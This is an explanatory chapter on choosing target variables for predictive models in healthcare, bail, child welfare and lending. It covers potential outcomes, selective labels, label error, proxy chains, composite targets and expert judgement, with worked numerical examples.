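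In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem with a newer kind of model that graphs each feature's effect on risk separately. They trained and tested it on data from 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The data had 46 features, none of which recorded the patient's later treatment. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with a c statistic of 0.857 against 0.843. Its graphs showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, as before, and that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease to the list. The old neural network had probably learned these patterns as well, but the program that exposed the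 asthma problem had produced no rules about them.

An expert can repair such a model by deleting the asthma graph or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it gives an asthmatic patient the same score as a similar patient without asthma, which is still too low. Redrawing it means deciding how much higher the risk should be, and the data don't contain that number. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, also attributes the pattern to people with asthma often seeking care sooner. They would presumably still arrive early if the hospital stopped giving them intensive care, so part of the apparent protection may be real, and a doctor who redraws the graph has to guess how much.

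### Two risks for the same patient

Statisticians describe the problem with two *potential outcomes* for each patient. Y(1) is what would happen with the intervention, and Y(0) is what would happen without it. If T is 1 for patients who received the intervention and 0 for the others, the recorded outcome is

Y = T × Y(1) + (1 − T) × Y(0)

Each patient's record therefore contains only one of the two.

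A doctor deciding whom to treat usually wants to know E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome that patients with features X would have without the intervention. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, this average is a probability. A model trained in the ordinary way estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under the mix of treatments doctors chose in the past. Before choosing a method, a team should state which of the two is its *estimand*, the quantity the model is supposed to estimate. E[Y | X] is the right choice for a manager who wants to forecast next year's deaths and expects care to stay the same.

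The two can rank patients in opposite orders. Suppose a hospital saw 1,000 severe and 1,000 moderate cases of an illness, and doctors intensively treated most of the severe cases but few of the moderate ones.

| | Severe cases | Moderate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of deterioration without treatment | 40% | 20% |
| Risk of deterioration with treatment | 10% | 15% |
| Share who received treatment | 90% | 10% |
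| Deteriorated without treatment | 40 of 100 | 180 of 900 |
| Deteriorated with treatment | 90 of 900 | 15 of 100 |
| Recorded risk | 13% | 19.5% |

The recorded risk is an average of the two true risks, weighted by how many patients received treatment:

Severe: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%

Moderate: 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 20% = 19.5%

A model trained on these records ranks every moderate case above every severe one. It is perfectly calibrated, and it would stay so next year if doctors ignored it. But if the hospital gave that year's 1,000 treatments to the patients with the highest scores, they would all go to moderate cases, and the number of patients who deteriorate would rise from 325 to 550. If the hospital instead ranked patients by their risk without treatment, the number would fall to 300.

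In this example, the severe cases also benefit more from treatment, by 30 percentage points compared with 5 for the others. When the riskiest patients are not the ones who benefit most, a team that wants to rank patients by benefit also has to estimate Y(1).

### Learning from untreated cases

Zhang and Coston, whose main subject is whether language models notice this problem, set out two ways to estimate E[Y(0) | X] from ordinary records. The simpler one is to train the model only on people who did not receive the intervention. In the example, 40 of the 100 untreated severe patients deteriorated, which gives the correct 40%, and 180 of the 900 untreated moderate patients did, which gives 20%. The reasoning takes two steps:

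E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first step assumes *no unmeasured confounding*, which means that, among patients with the same recorded features, treated patients would, without treatment, have had the same risk as untreated patients. The second step assumes *consistency*, which means that an untreated patient's recorded outcome is Y(0). This assumption would fail if one patient's treatment affected another's outcome, as when a vaccine also protects the neighbours of people who receive it.

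The method also needs *overlap*, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. If the doctors had treated all 1,000 severe patients, the records would not show what happens to severe patients without treatment. Similarly, a dataset of only hospital admissions could not show what happens to patients whom doctors send home.

The alternative is to weight each untreated patient by 1/P(T = 0 | X), where P(T = 0 | X) is the chance that a patient with characteristics X goes untreated, and to give treated patients a weight of zero. Only one in ten severe patients went untreated, so each untreated severe patient has a weight of 10, and their 40 deteriorations become 400 per 1,000. Nine in ten moderate patients went untreated, so each untreated moderate patient has a weight of 1/0.9, and their 180 deteriorations become 200.

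Weighting gives the same risk estimates within each group as training on untreated cases, but it changes averages over everyone. Of the 1,000 untreated patients, 220 (22%) deteriorated, but most of the untreated patients were moderate cases. With weights, the estimate is 30%, the correct figure for all 2,000 patients. Weighting can also help when a model is too simple to fit both groups well, because an unweighted model would mostly fit the moderate cases. But if overlap is poor, weighting gives a few records enormous influence. If only one severe patient in 1,000 had gone untreated, the estimate for all severe patients would depend on that person's outcome.

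Unmeasured confounding is the hardest of these problems to detect. Suppose half of the severe patients are frail, and that without treatment 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the others would deteriorate. The average risk is still 40%. Doctors can see who is frail, but nobody records it, and they leave only 20 frail patients untreated, along with 80 of the others. Among those 100 patients, 28 deteriorate. A model trained on them estimates the untreated risk for severe patients at 28% instead of 40%, and weighting doesn't help, because the weights depend only on recorded features. If doctors instead withheld treatment from patients who were already dying, the model would overestimate the risk.

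### Bail and outcomes seen after only one decision

Sometimes one of the possible decisions leaves no useful outcome to record. A judge deciding on bail wants to know what a defendant would do if released, but the records show this only for defendants who were released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

A team could train a model on released defendants, just as a hospital could train one on untreated patients, but both would have to assume that the earlier decisions did not depend on unrecorded information that also predicts the outcome. Judges meet defendants in court and may notice things that are not in the file. If they release young men with long records only when something else about them is reassuring, the data will understate the risk associated with such records.

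In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) dealt with this partly by comparing lenient and strict judges, who hear similar cases because courts assign cases almost at random. Suppose that two judges each hear 100 cases. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom police rearrest 18, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom police rearrest 14. Researchers have outcomes for all 90 people the lenient judge released, so they can check what would have happened if the court had also jailed the ten whom an algorithm rated riskiest. If seven of those ten were rearrested, the other 80 account for only 11 rearrests, three fewer than under the strict judge. The comparison is limited because nobody knows what the ten people the lenient judge jailed would have done.

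In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These large gains assume that courts would follow the algorithm's ranking, and no court did so in the simulation.

Judges may also have goals that the label omits, such as preventing violent crime in particular or reducing racial inequities in who goes to jail. If so, an algorithm can do better than a judge at preventing crime in general just because the judge was also pursuing another goal. Kleinberg and colleagues checked both goals and found that violent crime fell too, and that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. These checks work well for goals they could measure, but a judge might also release a mother so that her children do not go into care. If police arrested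 her again, her release would count as a mistake in a comparison based on crime.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using experts' decisions to fill some of the gaps. Where experts consistently make the same decision about a kind of case, the method uses that decision as the label, and elsewhere it uses the recorded outcome. This would have worked well for asthma, since doctors consistently treated asthmatic patients as high-risk. It works badly if the experts share a mistake. If every judge wrongly jailed a certain kind of defendant, the model would learn to recommend jail for them too, and there would be no outcomes from released defendants of that kind to reveal the mistake.

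### A test on child-welfare calls

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) compared the two estimands in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, using more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, each with over 1,000 features. The intervention was an investigation, and the outcome was another referral to the hotline within six months. They trained one model on all calls, to estimate E[Y | X], and another only on calls the county had not investigated, to estimate E[Y(0) | X].

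The usual test, which compares predictions with recorded outcomes, made the worse model look better. The model trained on all calls looked more accurate, and the other seemed to overestimate risk. This was expected because the second model predicts what would happen without an investigation, and an investigation can lower a family's risk. When the researchers tested the models on uninvestigated calls alone, they performed about equally well. This test was also misleading, since those families differed from the ones the county investigated.

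Coston and colleagues therefore used a *doubly robust* estimate, which combines a prediction for every case with a weighted correction from the untreated ones. In the hospital example, suppose a model puts the untreated risk of severe patients at 30%. At that rate, 30 of the 100 untreated patients would deteriorate, but 40 did. Each untreated patient counts ten times, so the ten extra cases add 100 per 1,000 and raise the estimate to 40%. With enough data, the method gives the right answer if either the model of outcomes or the model of who gets treated is correct. By this measure, the model trained on uninvestigated calls was more accurate than the one trained on all calls, which underestimated the risk.

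The doubly robust estimate still assumes no unmeasured confounding, so the team also compared the scores with social workers' decisions. After a call, workers may investigate, then offer services, and finally place a child outside the home. If they judge risk competently, a good model's scores should rise with each step. The scores rose for the model trained on uninvestigated calls, but the other model gave more high scores to uninvestigated families than to any other group. If the county had used that other model to choose half of all calls for investigation, the share it actually investigated, it would have dismissed nearly half of the cases in which workers later placed the child. With the model trained on uninvestigated calls, it would have dismissed 27% of them.

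This check depends on past decisions, since a model that only imitated the workers would also pass it. The better model was also weak at predicting which investigated cases would end in placement, with a c statistic of 0.62. But the model trained on all calls scored 0.48, which is worse than guessing. The obvious explanation is decision dependency, because that model had learned to treat families as safe when services had helped them.

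The choice of outcome involved a compromise. Placement after a call is recorded only for families the county investigated, so it cannot show what the risk would have been without an investigation, whereas any family can be referred again, investigated or not. But further referrals are a doubtful measure of harm, so the developers of the county's own tool had stopped using them as a target.

Decision dependency can also distort tests of fairness. The better model looked badly calibrated by race when the team used recorded outcomes, because Black families were more likely to receive interventions that lowered their risk. It was well calibrated when the team used the doubly robust estimate. Coston and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that perfectly predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Suppose it flags 20 boys and 20 girls, but tutoring clashes with the girls'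 sports practice, so only boys attend. If ten of the flagged boys get a tutor and pass, the records will show ten false alarms for boys and none for girls, even though the model made no mistakes.

### When treatment also changes the error in the label

An outcome that an earlier decision has changed can also be measured with error. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who is left out of a care programme and has a heart attack that no doctor diagnoses. In the programme he would have avoided the heart attack, but a doctor would have diagnosed one by mistake. The records would be wrong whichever decision the hospital made, and the programme would appear to cause heart attacks.

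They found a milder version of this when they revisited Obermeyer and colleagues' study of health-care costs. Cost was a different kind of proxy for patients in the extra-care programme than for everyone else:

| | Low-need patients with high costs | High-need patients with low costs |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the programme | 37% | 39% |
| In the programme | 64% | 13% |

This is what one would expect if the programme's closer supervision led to higher bills, whatever a patient's need. Write α for the rate in the first column and β for the rate in the second. If a patient has a probability p of being in high need, then

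probability of high cost = (1 − β) × p + α × (1 − p)

For a patient with a 50% chance of high need, this comes to 49% outside the programme and about 76% in it. A data scientist who knows α and β can work backwards from the cost to the need, but only with the right pair of rates. If she applied the rates for the whole population, 37% and 38%, to the patient in the programme, she would calculate a 154% probability of high need.

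Guerdan and colleagues correct for treatment and label error together, by weighting the cases and adjusting the loss function for the error rates under each treatment. They tested this in a simulation with 60,000 cases and five combinations of error rates. A model trained on perfect labels that ignored treatment was right about 61% of the time, and one that allowed for treatment but not for label error was right between 51% and 75% of the time. Correcting for both with the true error rates gave 73–75%, close to the 77% achieved by a model trained on the true outcomes. Much of the benefit depends on knowing those rates. When the method had to estimate them from the data, its accuracy was only 65–69%, and in two of the five combinations correcting for treatment alone would have been better.

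That knowledge must come partly from outside the data. The method needs two "anchors". An anchor can be a kind of patient who certainly does not have the condition, a kind who certainly does, or the condition's true average rate in the population. If doctors can identify patients outside the programme who are definitely not in high need, and 37% of them have high costs anyway, then α is 37%. For other conditions, a biopsy might confirm that some patients have the disease, or researchers might have estimated how many heart attacks go undiagnosed.

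The basic version of the method also assumes the error rates are the same for everyone who receives the same treatment. Cost doesn't meet this condition, because health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Guerdan and colleagues say their method can be combined with others that let the rates vary, but a team would then need to know more about each group.

### What to ask the people who made the decisions

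In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues list five faults that can affect a target variable. All five can arise when decisions affect the outcome, but only measurement error can arise when they don't, as when people and a model both count the objects in a picture. The table pairs each fault with a question for someone who knows how the decisions were made.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Question for an expert |
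|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The label differs from the construct | When would this record be wrong about a patient? |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | What did staff do for the patients who worried them most? |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible after only one decision | Whose outcome do we never see? |
| Selection bias | People who received one decision differ from the rest | Which patients almost always, or almost never, get treatment? |
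| Confounding | An unrecorded reason affected both the decision and the outcome | What did staff see or hear that nobody wrote down? |

Researchers often assume that these faults are absent. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of a model. In 66 of them, the researchers assumed that the label was the true outcome, that people and the model had the same relevant information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes.

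Experts can start with the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from *Ground(less) Truth*. They imagine a model that predicts the label with perfect accuracy and ask what would still worry them. A doctor who tried this on the pneumonia data might say, without needing to see the model, that even a perfect forecast of deaths under current care would give asthmatic patients low risk scores.

The last question in the table matters most, because no test on the records can show that unmeasured confounding is absent. Coston and colleagues thought it might be reasonable to assume this for the hotline, since the data covered most of the information that call screeners use, including their own ratings of risk and danger. *Ground(less) Truth*, which shares an author with that study, mentions what social workers learn over the phone as an example of information that a model lacks. The screeners could say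 how often they changed a decision because of something they heard on a call but did not enter in a form. If this happens every day, the team should not rely on the assumption.

A data scientist can also use an expert's answer to estimate roughly how large the error is. In the frailty example, doctors might estimate that half of all severe patients are frail, but only one in five of the severe patients left untreated. The data scientist could then try different assumed risks for frail patients and check whether severe cases ever rank below moderate ones. If they never do, the ranking is safe enough to use even though the percentages are wrong. Otherwise, the hospital could start recording frailty and wait for better data.

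Staff may also know of interventions that are missing from the records. At the hypothetical hospital with 200 places, a nurse might mention that ward staff have phoned discharged patients who live alone for years, without recording the calls. The data scientist could not train the model only on patients who had not been called, because the records would not show who they were. If the calls had worked, patients who live alone would look healthier than they would be without them, and the model would rank them too low for a programme that consists largely of phone calls.

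## Choosing among imperfect targets

Once experts have explained how each label was produced, a team usually finds that every label is flawed. It still has to pick one as the target, combine several, or give up.

Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists for *Measurement as Bricolage*. The data scientists started with the data they had, tried a target, looked at what was wrong with it and tried something else. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand.

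### What teams weigh

The data scientists judged targets by five criteria: validity, predictive performance, simplicity, portability and resource requirements. *Simplicity* is how easily the team can explain and maintain the model. *Portability* is whether another hospital or school, which may keep different records, could use the same target. *Resource requirements* are the time, money and staff the target requires.

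Practical criteria often outweighed validity. The head of a data science team at an education company rejected an essay scorer that predicted several outcomes at once. It would have been more valid, but the extra parts made the code "flakier". A data scientist on a mathematics tutoring platform could have measured pupils better by testing them more often, but thought the tests would take up too much of the school calendar.

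Large technology companies make similar compromises. *proxymate* (2026) describes a method for checking proxies at Meta, where several teams chose a proxy that fitted their existing systems over the statistically best one.

### Five ways to change a target

*Piggybacking* means adopting a choice that others have already made. The essay-scoring team did this when it chose quadratic weighted kappa, the most prominent metric in the field, as its success criterion. This metric penalises large errors much more than small ones. The team's model graded essays from one to six but almost never gave a six, and some students rewrote an essay 30 to 60 times trying to get one.

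A penalty of this kind favours cautious predictions. Suppose an essay has a 40% chance of deserving a six, a 35% chance of deserving a five and a 25% chance of deserving a four. Six is the most likely grade, but predicting a five gives an expected squared error of 0.65, compared with 1.35 for a six. The team switched to a metric that left students some chance of a perfect score.

*Composing* means building one target out of several outcomes. One data scientist wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of first-year college students, and defined it as the gap between a student's school grades and the grades expected from their admissions test scores. While teaching a first-year class, the data scientist noticed that students with low predicted work ethic were more willing to copy homework. The predictions also matched who stayed at college and graduated. This is some evidence of validity,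 but a student who worked night shifts, or whose school marked harshly, would also have lower grades than expected and so be labelled as having a poor work ethic.

*Swapping* means replacing one outcome with another. A researcher predicting the complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function. The new target was easier to predict partly because the model's features included biomarkers closely related to those that defined it. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model meant for clinical use.

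*Bridging* means predicting an outcome that is easy to measure and checking it against a better one that is available for only a few cases. The tutoring company wanted to know whether rewriting its lessons had helped weak readers, but only a small fraction of schools shared reading test scores. A data scientist estimated pupils' reading ability from their behaviour in an early lesson and checked the estimates against the available scores. This was adequate for comparing versions of a lesson, but the data scientist would have wanted stronger evidence for a decision such as university admissions.

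*Refining* a target means adjusting its definition while keeping the basic idea. A vet and a data scientist did this when they revised the definition of an animal disease 20 to 30 times. Vets could recognise a diabetic dog but found it hard to write down rules that a computer could apply to records. Whenever the two found animals in the wrong group, they added a rule, for example about white blood cell counts. They stopped when the definition covered the main features of the disease, and the data scientist accepted that about 10% of the labels would be wrong. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on which labels are wrong, because errors scattered at random do less damage than errors concentrated in one breed.

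Sometimes none of this works, and the team has to abandon the project. One team built a model to find patients in general care who might have coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. It predicted test results accurately, but a data scientist realised that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill. The team wanted to use the model on everyone who came to the clinic, and the records didn't show how accurate it would be for people who seemed well. The team couldn't find a way round the problem and dropped the project. The data scientist later learned of case-control methods, which are standard in biostatistics and would have suited the data, so a team with different training might have saved the model. Stopping was still the right decision for a team that didn't know of these methods. At Meta, too, the main benefit of checking proxies was often that teams rejected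 bad ones before using them in decisions.

### A firm standard for accuracy and a soft one for validity

Guerdan and colleagues noticed that participants compromised more readily on validity than on predictive performance. Several participants had a firm cut-off for performance. The data scientist who modelled work ethic, for instance, would go ahead with a project only if the c statistic reached 0.7. Nobody described a similar cut-off for validity, and participants accepted weaker validity when doing so made the work simpler or cheaper. This is probably because performance can be reported as a single number, while assessing validity requires several kinds of evidence and a judgement.

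The hypothetical hospital with 200 places shows how this can affect the choice of target. Suppose nurses rate the validity of four possible targets from 0 to 1, and the data scientist uses the c statistic to measure how accurately a model predicts each one.

| Target | Validity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A: decline that nurses, reading old notes, judge preventable | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| B: flare-up of a chronic condition | 0.7 | 0.78 |
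| C: emergency admission | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| D: high total cost | 0.3 | 0.88 |

The team can drop C because B *dominates* it, meaning that B is both more valid and more accurate. None of the remaining three dominates another, so they form a *Pareto front*, where switching from one to another improves either validity or accuracy but worsens the other.

An accuracy cut-off of 0.70 would also exclude A, the most valid option. If the team then picked the most accurate remaining option, it would choose D, the least valid of the four.

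A cut-off of 0.70 has no special meaning for the hospital. The Welsh emergency admission score would have passed it easily but brought no net benefit. A model that scores 0.66 on a good target could still be worth having if the hospital's current way of choosing patients does worse. The team should base any cut-off on how well staff choose patients without a model.

Another approach is to give validity a weight w between 0 and 1 and choose the target with the highest value of

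w × validity + (1 − w) × accuracy

A wins if w is above 0.375, B wins between 0.2 and 0.375, and D wins below 0.2. With equal weights, A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.74. A c statistic of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the team might reasonably rescale accuracy to run from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). A's accuracy becomes 0.32 and B's becomes 0.56, and with the same weights B wins by 0.63 to 0.61. Because rescaling one column can change the winner, the team should not let the formula make the decision, but the formula is useful for finding out how close the options are.

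Guerdan and colleagues recommend that teams set a minimum standard for every criterion before they start, to prevent what they call *standard erosion*, in which a team relaxes one standard a little with each new attempt. If the hospital required at least 0.6 for validity and 0.70 for accuracy, only B would remain. If the accuracy minimum were 0.65 instead, A would also remain, and the hospital would have to decide whether A's greater validity was worth the lower accuracy and the hours nurses would spend reading notes.

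Some researchers have proposed a stricter rule that a team must fix its target before training any model. Guerdan and colleagues object that this would stop people learning from the data as they work. Minimum standards seem the better compromise, though the validity standard is only as reliable as the nurses' ratings.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a statistical test that can help with one part of that judgement, which is checking whether a model predicts something it should not. The team names one or more acceptable proxies and one impermissible outcome, such as race. The model passes if there is evidence that its average loss, after calibration for each outcome, is higher on the impermissible outcome than on every acceptable proxy. In an example about student admissions, a model passed the test for gender but not for race. Failing is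 inconclusive because the test may miss a real difference, and passing is no evidence that the acceptable proxies were good ones.

### An experiment on the pull of performance figures

Software can now train a model for a new target in seconds, so a team that once had time to compare a few targets can compare dozens. Guo and colleagues tested whether this leads people to choose better targets. They recruited 48 students who had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning and asked them to imagine working in a university's student affairs office during the COVID-19 pandemic. One task was to find students with mental health problems, who would be offered therapy, and the other was to find students whose academic performance had dropped, who would be offered tutoring.

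Each task came with ten yes-or-no outcomes. For mental health, these ranged from frequent worry about one's mental health to frequent hand-washing. Participants could use one outcome or join two with "or", which gave them 55 candidate targets (10 single outcomes and 45 pairs). For each candidate, the software trained a model and reported its *sensitivity*, the share of students with a positive label whom the model identified.

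The interface had four versions. One offered no recommendations, and the others ranked the candidates by relevance to the task, by sensitivity, or by a combination of the two that put the Pareto front at the top. Each student did both tasks, using a different version for each, so 24 students used each version.

The table shows the differences between the targets people finally chose. The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, a value of 0.8 is considered large.

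| Comparison | Relevance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto ranking against sensitivity ranking | 1.34 higher | 1.13 lower |
| Relevance ranking against sensitivity ranking | 1.33 higher | 0.84 lower |
| Pareto ranking against no recommendations | 1.16 higher | 0.84 lower |
| Relevance ranking against no recommendations | 1.14 higher | not reported |

The group without recommendations is the most interesting because nobody steered its choices. On average, these participants began with highly relevant candidates and moved towards ones that were easier to predict, apparently without noticing. People in all four groups described their final choice as "moderately relevant".

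An earlier experiment by Guo and colleagues, with 20 students, found much the same. When the software put easily predicted candidates first, participants chose targets that covered 45% of the relevant themes in the survey, compared with 57% when they picked the outcomes themselves. They also found it easier to decide and to reach a target that satisfied them. Guo and colleagues had expected participants to reject irrelevant candidates despite the ordering.

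The size of the effect in the larger experiment is less certain than the table suggests. The software scored relevance by comparing a candidate's wording with the goal's. Two of the interfaces displayed this score, so their users had help choosing targets that would score well. When the researchers scored relevance from participants' own judgements of pairs of candidates, the advantage of the Pareto ranking over the sensitivity ranking fell from 1.34 to 0.84. Its advantage over no recommendations fell from 1.16 to 0.75 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.066).

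Guo and colleagues also designed the experiment so that relevance and sensitivity conflicted. For the academic task, they reused the mental health data and renamed the outcomes, giving the most relevant name to the outcome that was hardest to predict. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when the two conflict, but not how often such conflicts occur. The participants were students, not professionals, and the researchers accept that experts might be less swayed by high sensitivity.

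The remedy takes little enough effort to be worth trying anyway. People took 286 seconds on average with the Pareto ranking and 402 without recommendations, though this difference could be due to chance. Of the 24 people, 18 preferred the ranking to the other interface they had used. A team without such software could ask its experts to rate each target before they see how well a model predicts it.

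### A chain of proxies in car finance

A team that lacks data can move away from its goal even before it has an accuracy score to improve. Passi and Barocas studied a car-finance team whose target changed in three steps from the quality of a lead (a possible borrower whose details the company could sell) to a credit score above 500. They call this a *chain of proxies*.

Each link in such a chain can look acceptable even when the whole chain does not. Suppose each of the three links is right for 80% of borrowers, whether they are good or bad leads, and the errors at each link are independent. After two links the proxy is right for 68% of borrowers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, since two errors cancel), and after three for about 61%. A team that swaps targets should therefore compare each new target with the original goal rather than with the target it replaces.

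The last proxy was also hard to predict. The company had credit scores for only about 10% of its leads, and they came as ranges that differed between suppliers. The threshold of 500 meant the data scientist no longer had to reconcile the ranges, but many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, which straddles the threshold. At best, his models could separate them only slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by postcode did not help. A credit bureau sold richer data, but he could not tell whether it would help without buying it, and the company stopped the project two months later.

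Afterwards, a business analyst blamed the nature of the problem. He said that people with good credit are much alike, whereas bad credit has a thousand causes, such as divorce, gambling or an unstable income, and most of them are not in the data. The company had set out to improve its leads, but by then he was explaining why the team could not predict credit scores, the proxy that had replaced that goal.

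The change of target would also have affected borrowers. A model of dealers' decisions, the team's previous target, would have sent each person to the dealer most likely to lend to them. Almost everyone would have had some chance of a loan, but the model would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past choices. The threshold would have excluded people with low scores, though it might also have introduced dealers to customers unlike those they had financed before. Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which target is fairer. The answer depends on whether one cares more about each borrower's chance of a loan or about correcting bias among lenders. The company and its borrowers should decide that, rather than letting the choice depend on which data happen to be available.

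### What the weights in a composite target mean

A team that finds no single target good enough may combine several. It can do this before training, by merging the recorded outcomes into one label, or afterwards, by training a model for each outcome and adding up the predictions:

score = α₁ŷ₁ + α₂ŷ₂ + … + α_K ŷ_K

Here ŷ₁ to ŷ_K are a person's predictions for the K outcomes, and the weights α₁ to α_K add up to 1. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues prove in *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) that the two methods give the same result for linear regression and similar models. For other models, the results can differ. Separate predictions would let the hospital use its cost forecast for budgeting and change the weights without retraining.

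The weights in a combined target set how much each outcome counts relative to the others. In the Swedish ambulance tool, with weights of 4:2:1:1, ten extra percentage points in the chance of abnormal findings count as much as forty in the chance that the crew will give treatment. An unweighted sum also involves a choice, because it gives every outcome equal weight. Allegheny County's tool for deciding which homeless people should get housing first adds up the predicted chances of three events in the next twelve months: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency department visits. It therefore treats the same rise in any of the three as equally important. Because the sum includes jail bookings, a person's priority for housing also depends partly on how likely the police are to arrest them.

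When outcomes have different units, the team must first put them on a common scale, and Watson-Daniels and colleagues note that the choice of method affects the results. A common method is to divide each prediction by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between patients. Suppose the standard deviation is $8,000 for predicted cost and two for the predicted number of chronic conditions. With equal weights, one extra condition then counts as much as $4,000 of extra cost. If the standard deviation of predicted cost rises to $12,000 next year, one extra condition will count as much as $6,000 under the same weights, although nobody has decided to change how much illness matters. The team should write down how many dollars it wants one condition to count for and calculate the weights from that.

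A label that joins outcomes with "or" also has hidden weights. Suppose 4,000 of the hospital's 40,000 patients have an emergency admission in a year and 400 die, 300 of them after such an admission. The label "emergency admission or death" is then positive for 4,100 patients, only 100 of whom died without an emergency admission. The label gives a death the same weight as a night in hospital, and a model trained on it will mostly learn to predict admissions.

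Adding up predictions also lets one outcome make up for another. A fairly healthy patient with a very large predicted bill could outrank a sick patient with a small one. No set of positive weights will rule this out completely, so if the nurses find it unacceptable, the team should add a separate rule, such as a minimum number of predicted conditions.

### How the choice changes who is selected

Watson-Daniels and colleagues used synthetic data to repeat Obermeyer and colleagues' comparison of cost and illness labels. As in the original study, the choice of label had little effect on the share of each outcome found among the top 3% of patients, but it changed the proportion of those patients who were Black by more than ten percentage points.

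They then searched for the weights that maximised the number of Black patients in the top 3%. These were 5% on total cost, zero on avoidable cost and 95% on chronic conditions, and the combined score still identified high-cost patients reasonably well. Nearly all the weight fell on the outcome that arguably measures need best, which weakens the objection that a score weighted for its effect on one group may no longer describe need. If the search had favoured total cost, the team would have had to choose between measuring need and including more Black patients, and explain their choice.

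The choice also matters for individual patients. In a further analysis of part of the data, changing the weights could alter the decision for nearly 5% of patients. The figure was only about 1–2% when the researchers kept a single target and instead allowed models slightly less accurate than the best one. They call the effect of target choice *multi-target multiplicity*. It can make decisions hard to justify, because a patient who misses a place could point to another reasonable set of weights that would have given her one.

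When the programme took the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected qualified under every possible weighting. Watson-Daniels and colleagues argue that the case for giving these patients priority is strong, and that a team should think harder about its target if very few patients qualify under every weighting. The hospital could offer its first places to the patients who do and ask nurses to review the rest. The nurses should also consider patients who are not on the list, because those who never see a doctor would rank near the bottom whatever the weights.

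## What expert judgement adds and where it fails

The hypothetical hospital has relied on its nurses for several kinds of judgement. A team may want experts to name the goal, pick the relevant variables, label cases, or combine the facts of a case into a forecast, and someone who is good at one of these tasks can be poor at another.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a dispute that made little progress until somebody separated the judgements about ballistics from those about public policy. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets because the old kind too often left a wounded person able to shoot back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the new bullets caused worse injuries. Both sides turned to ballistics experts for support. As a result, policymakers made amateur judgements about ballistics,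 and ballistics experts made amateur judgements about public policy.

The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers only what a bullet should do. The policymakers said it should stop a person from returning fire, cause few serious injuries and spare bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three criteria. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally and added up the ratings. The bullet with the highest total had more stopping power than the standard bullet, and it was less likely to cause injury than either the standard bullet or the police chief's choice. The city adopted it. The choice of equal weights was only partly arbitrary, because any sensible weights would have picked one of the eight bullets on the Pareto front.

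### Experts against formulas

Unaided experts do worst at the last step, combining the facts into a prediction. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which trained people and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes from the same facts, and found that the formulas did better. Twenty-five years later, Dawes could not find any study in which people had predicted better than a formula given the same facts.

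One of his examples comes from the University of Oregon, where an admissions committee rated applicants to a graduate programme and teachers later rated how the students had turned out. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A regression formula that used test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of each applicant's college reached 0.38. Dawes then put the three variables on a common scale and simply added them up, and the correlation rose to 0.48. The committee's figure rests on only 23 of the 111 students, but other comparisons point the same way:

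| What they predicted | Judges | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a psychiatric patient had a neurosis or a psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The judges in the two middle rows were graduate students, so those results are weak evidence about experienced experts. But the judges in the first row were 29 clinical psychologists, and only five of them beat equal weights. In another study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right for 74% of the firms on average, while predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right for 80%.

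Equal weights can outperform regression because regression estimates its weights from data, and those estimates are unstable in small samples. Dawes puts the minimum at 15 to 20 cases per variable. The Illinois data had only nine per variable, while the psychiatric data had 78, and regression clearly outperformed equal weights on the psychiatric data.

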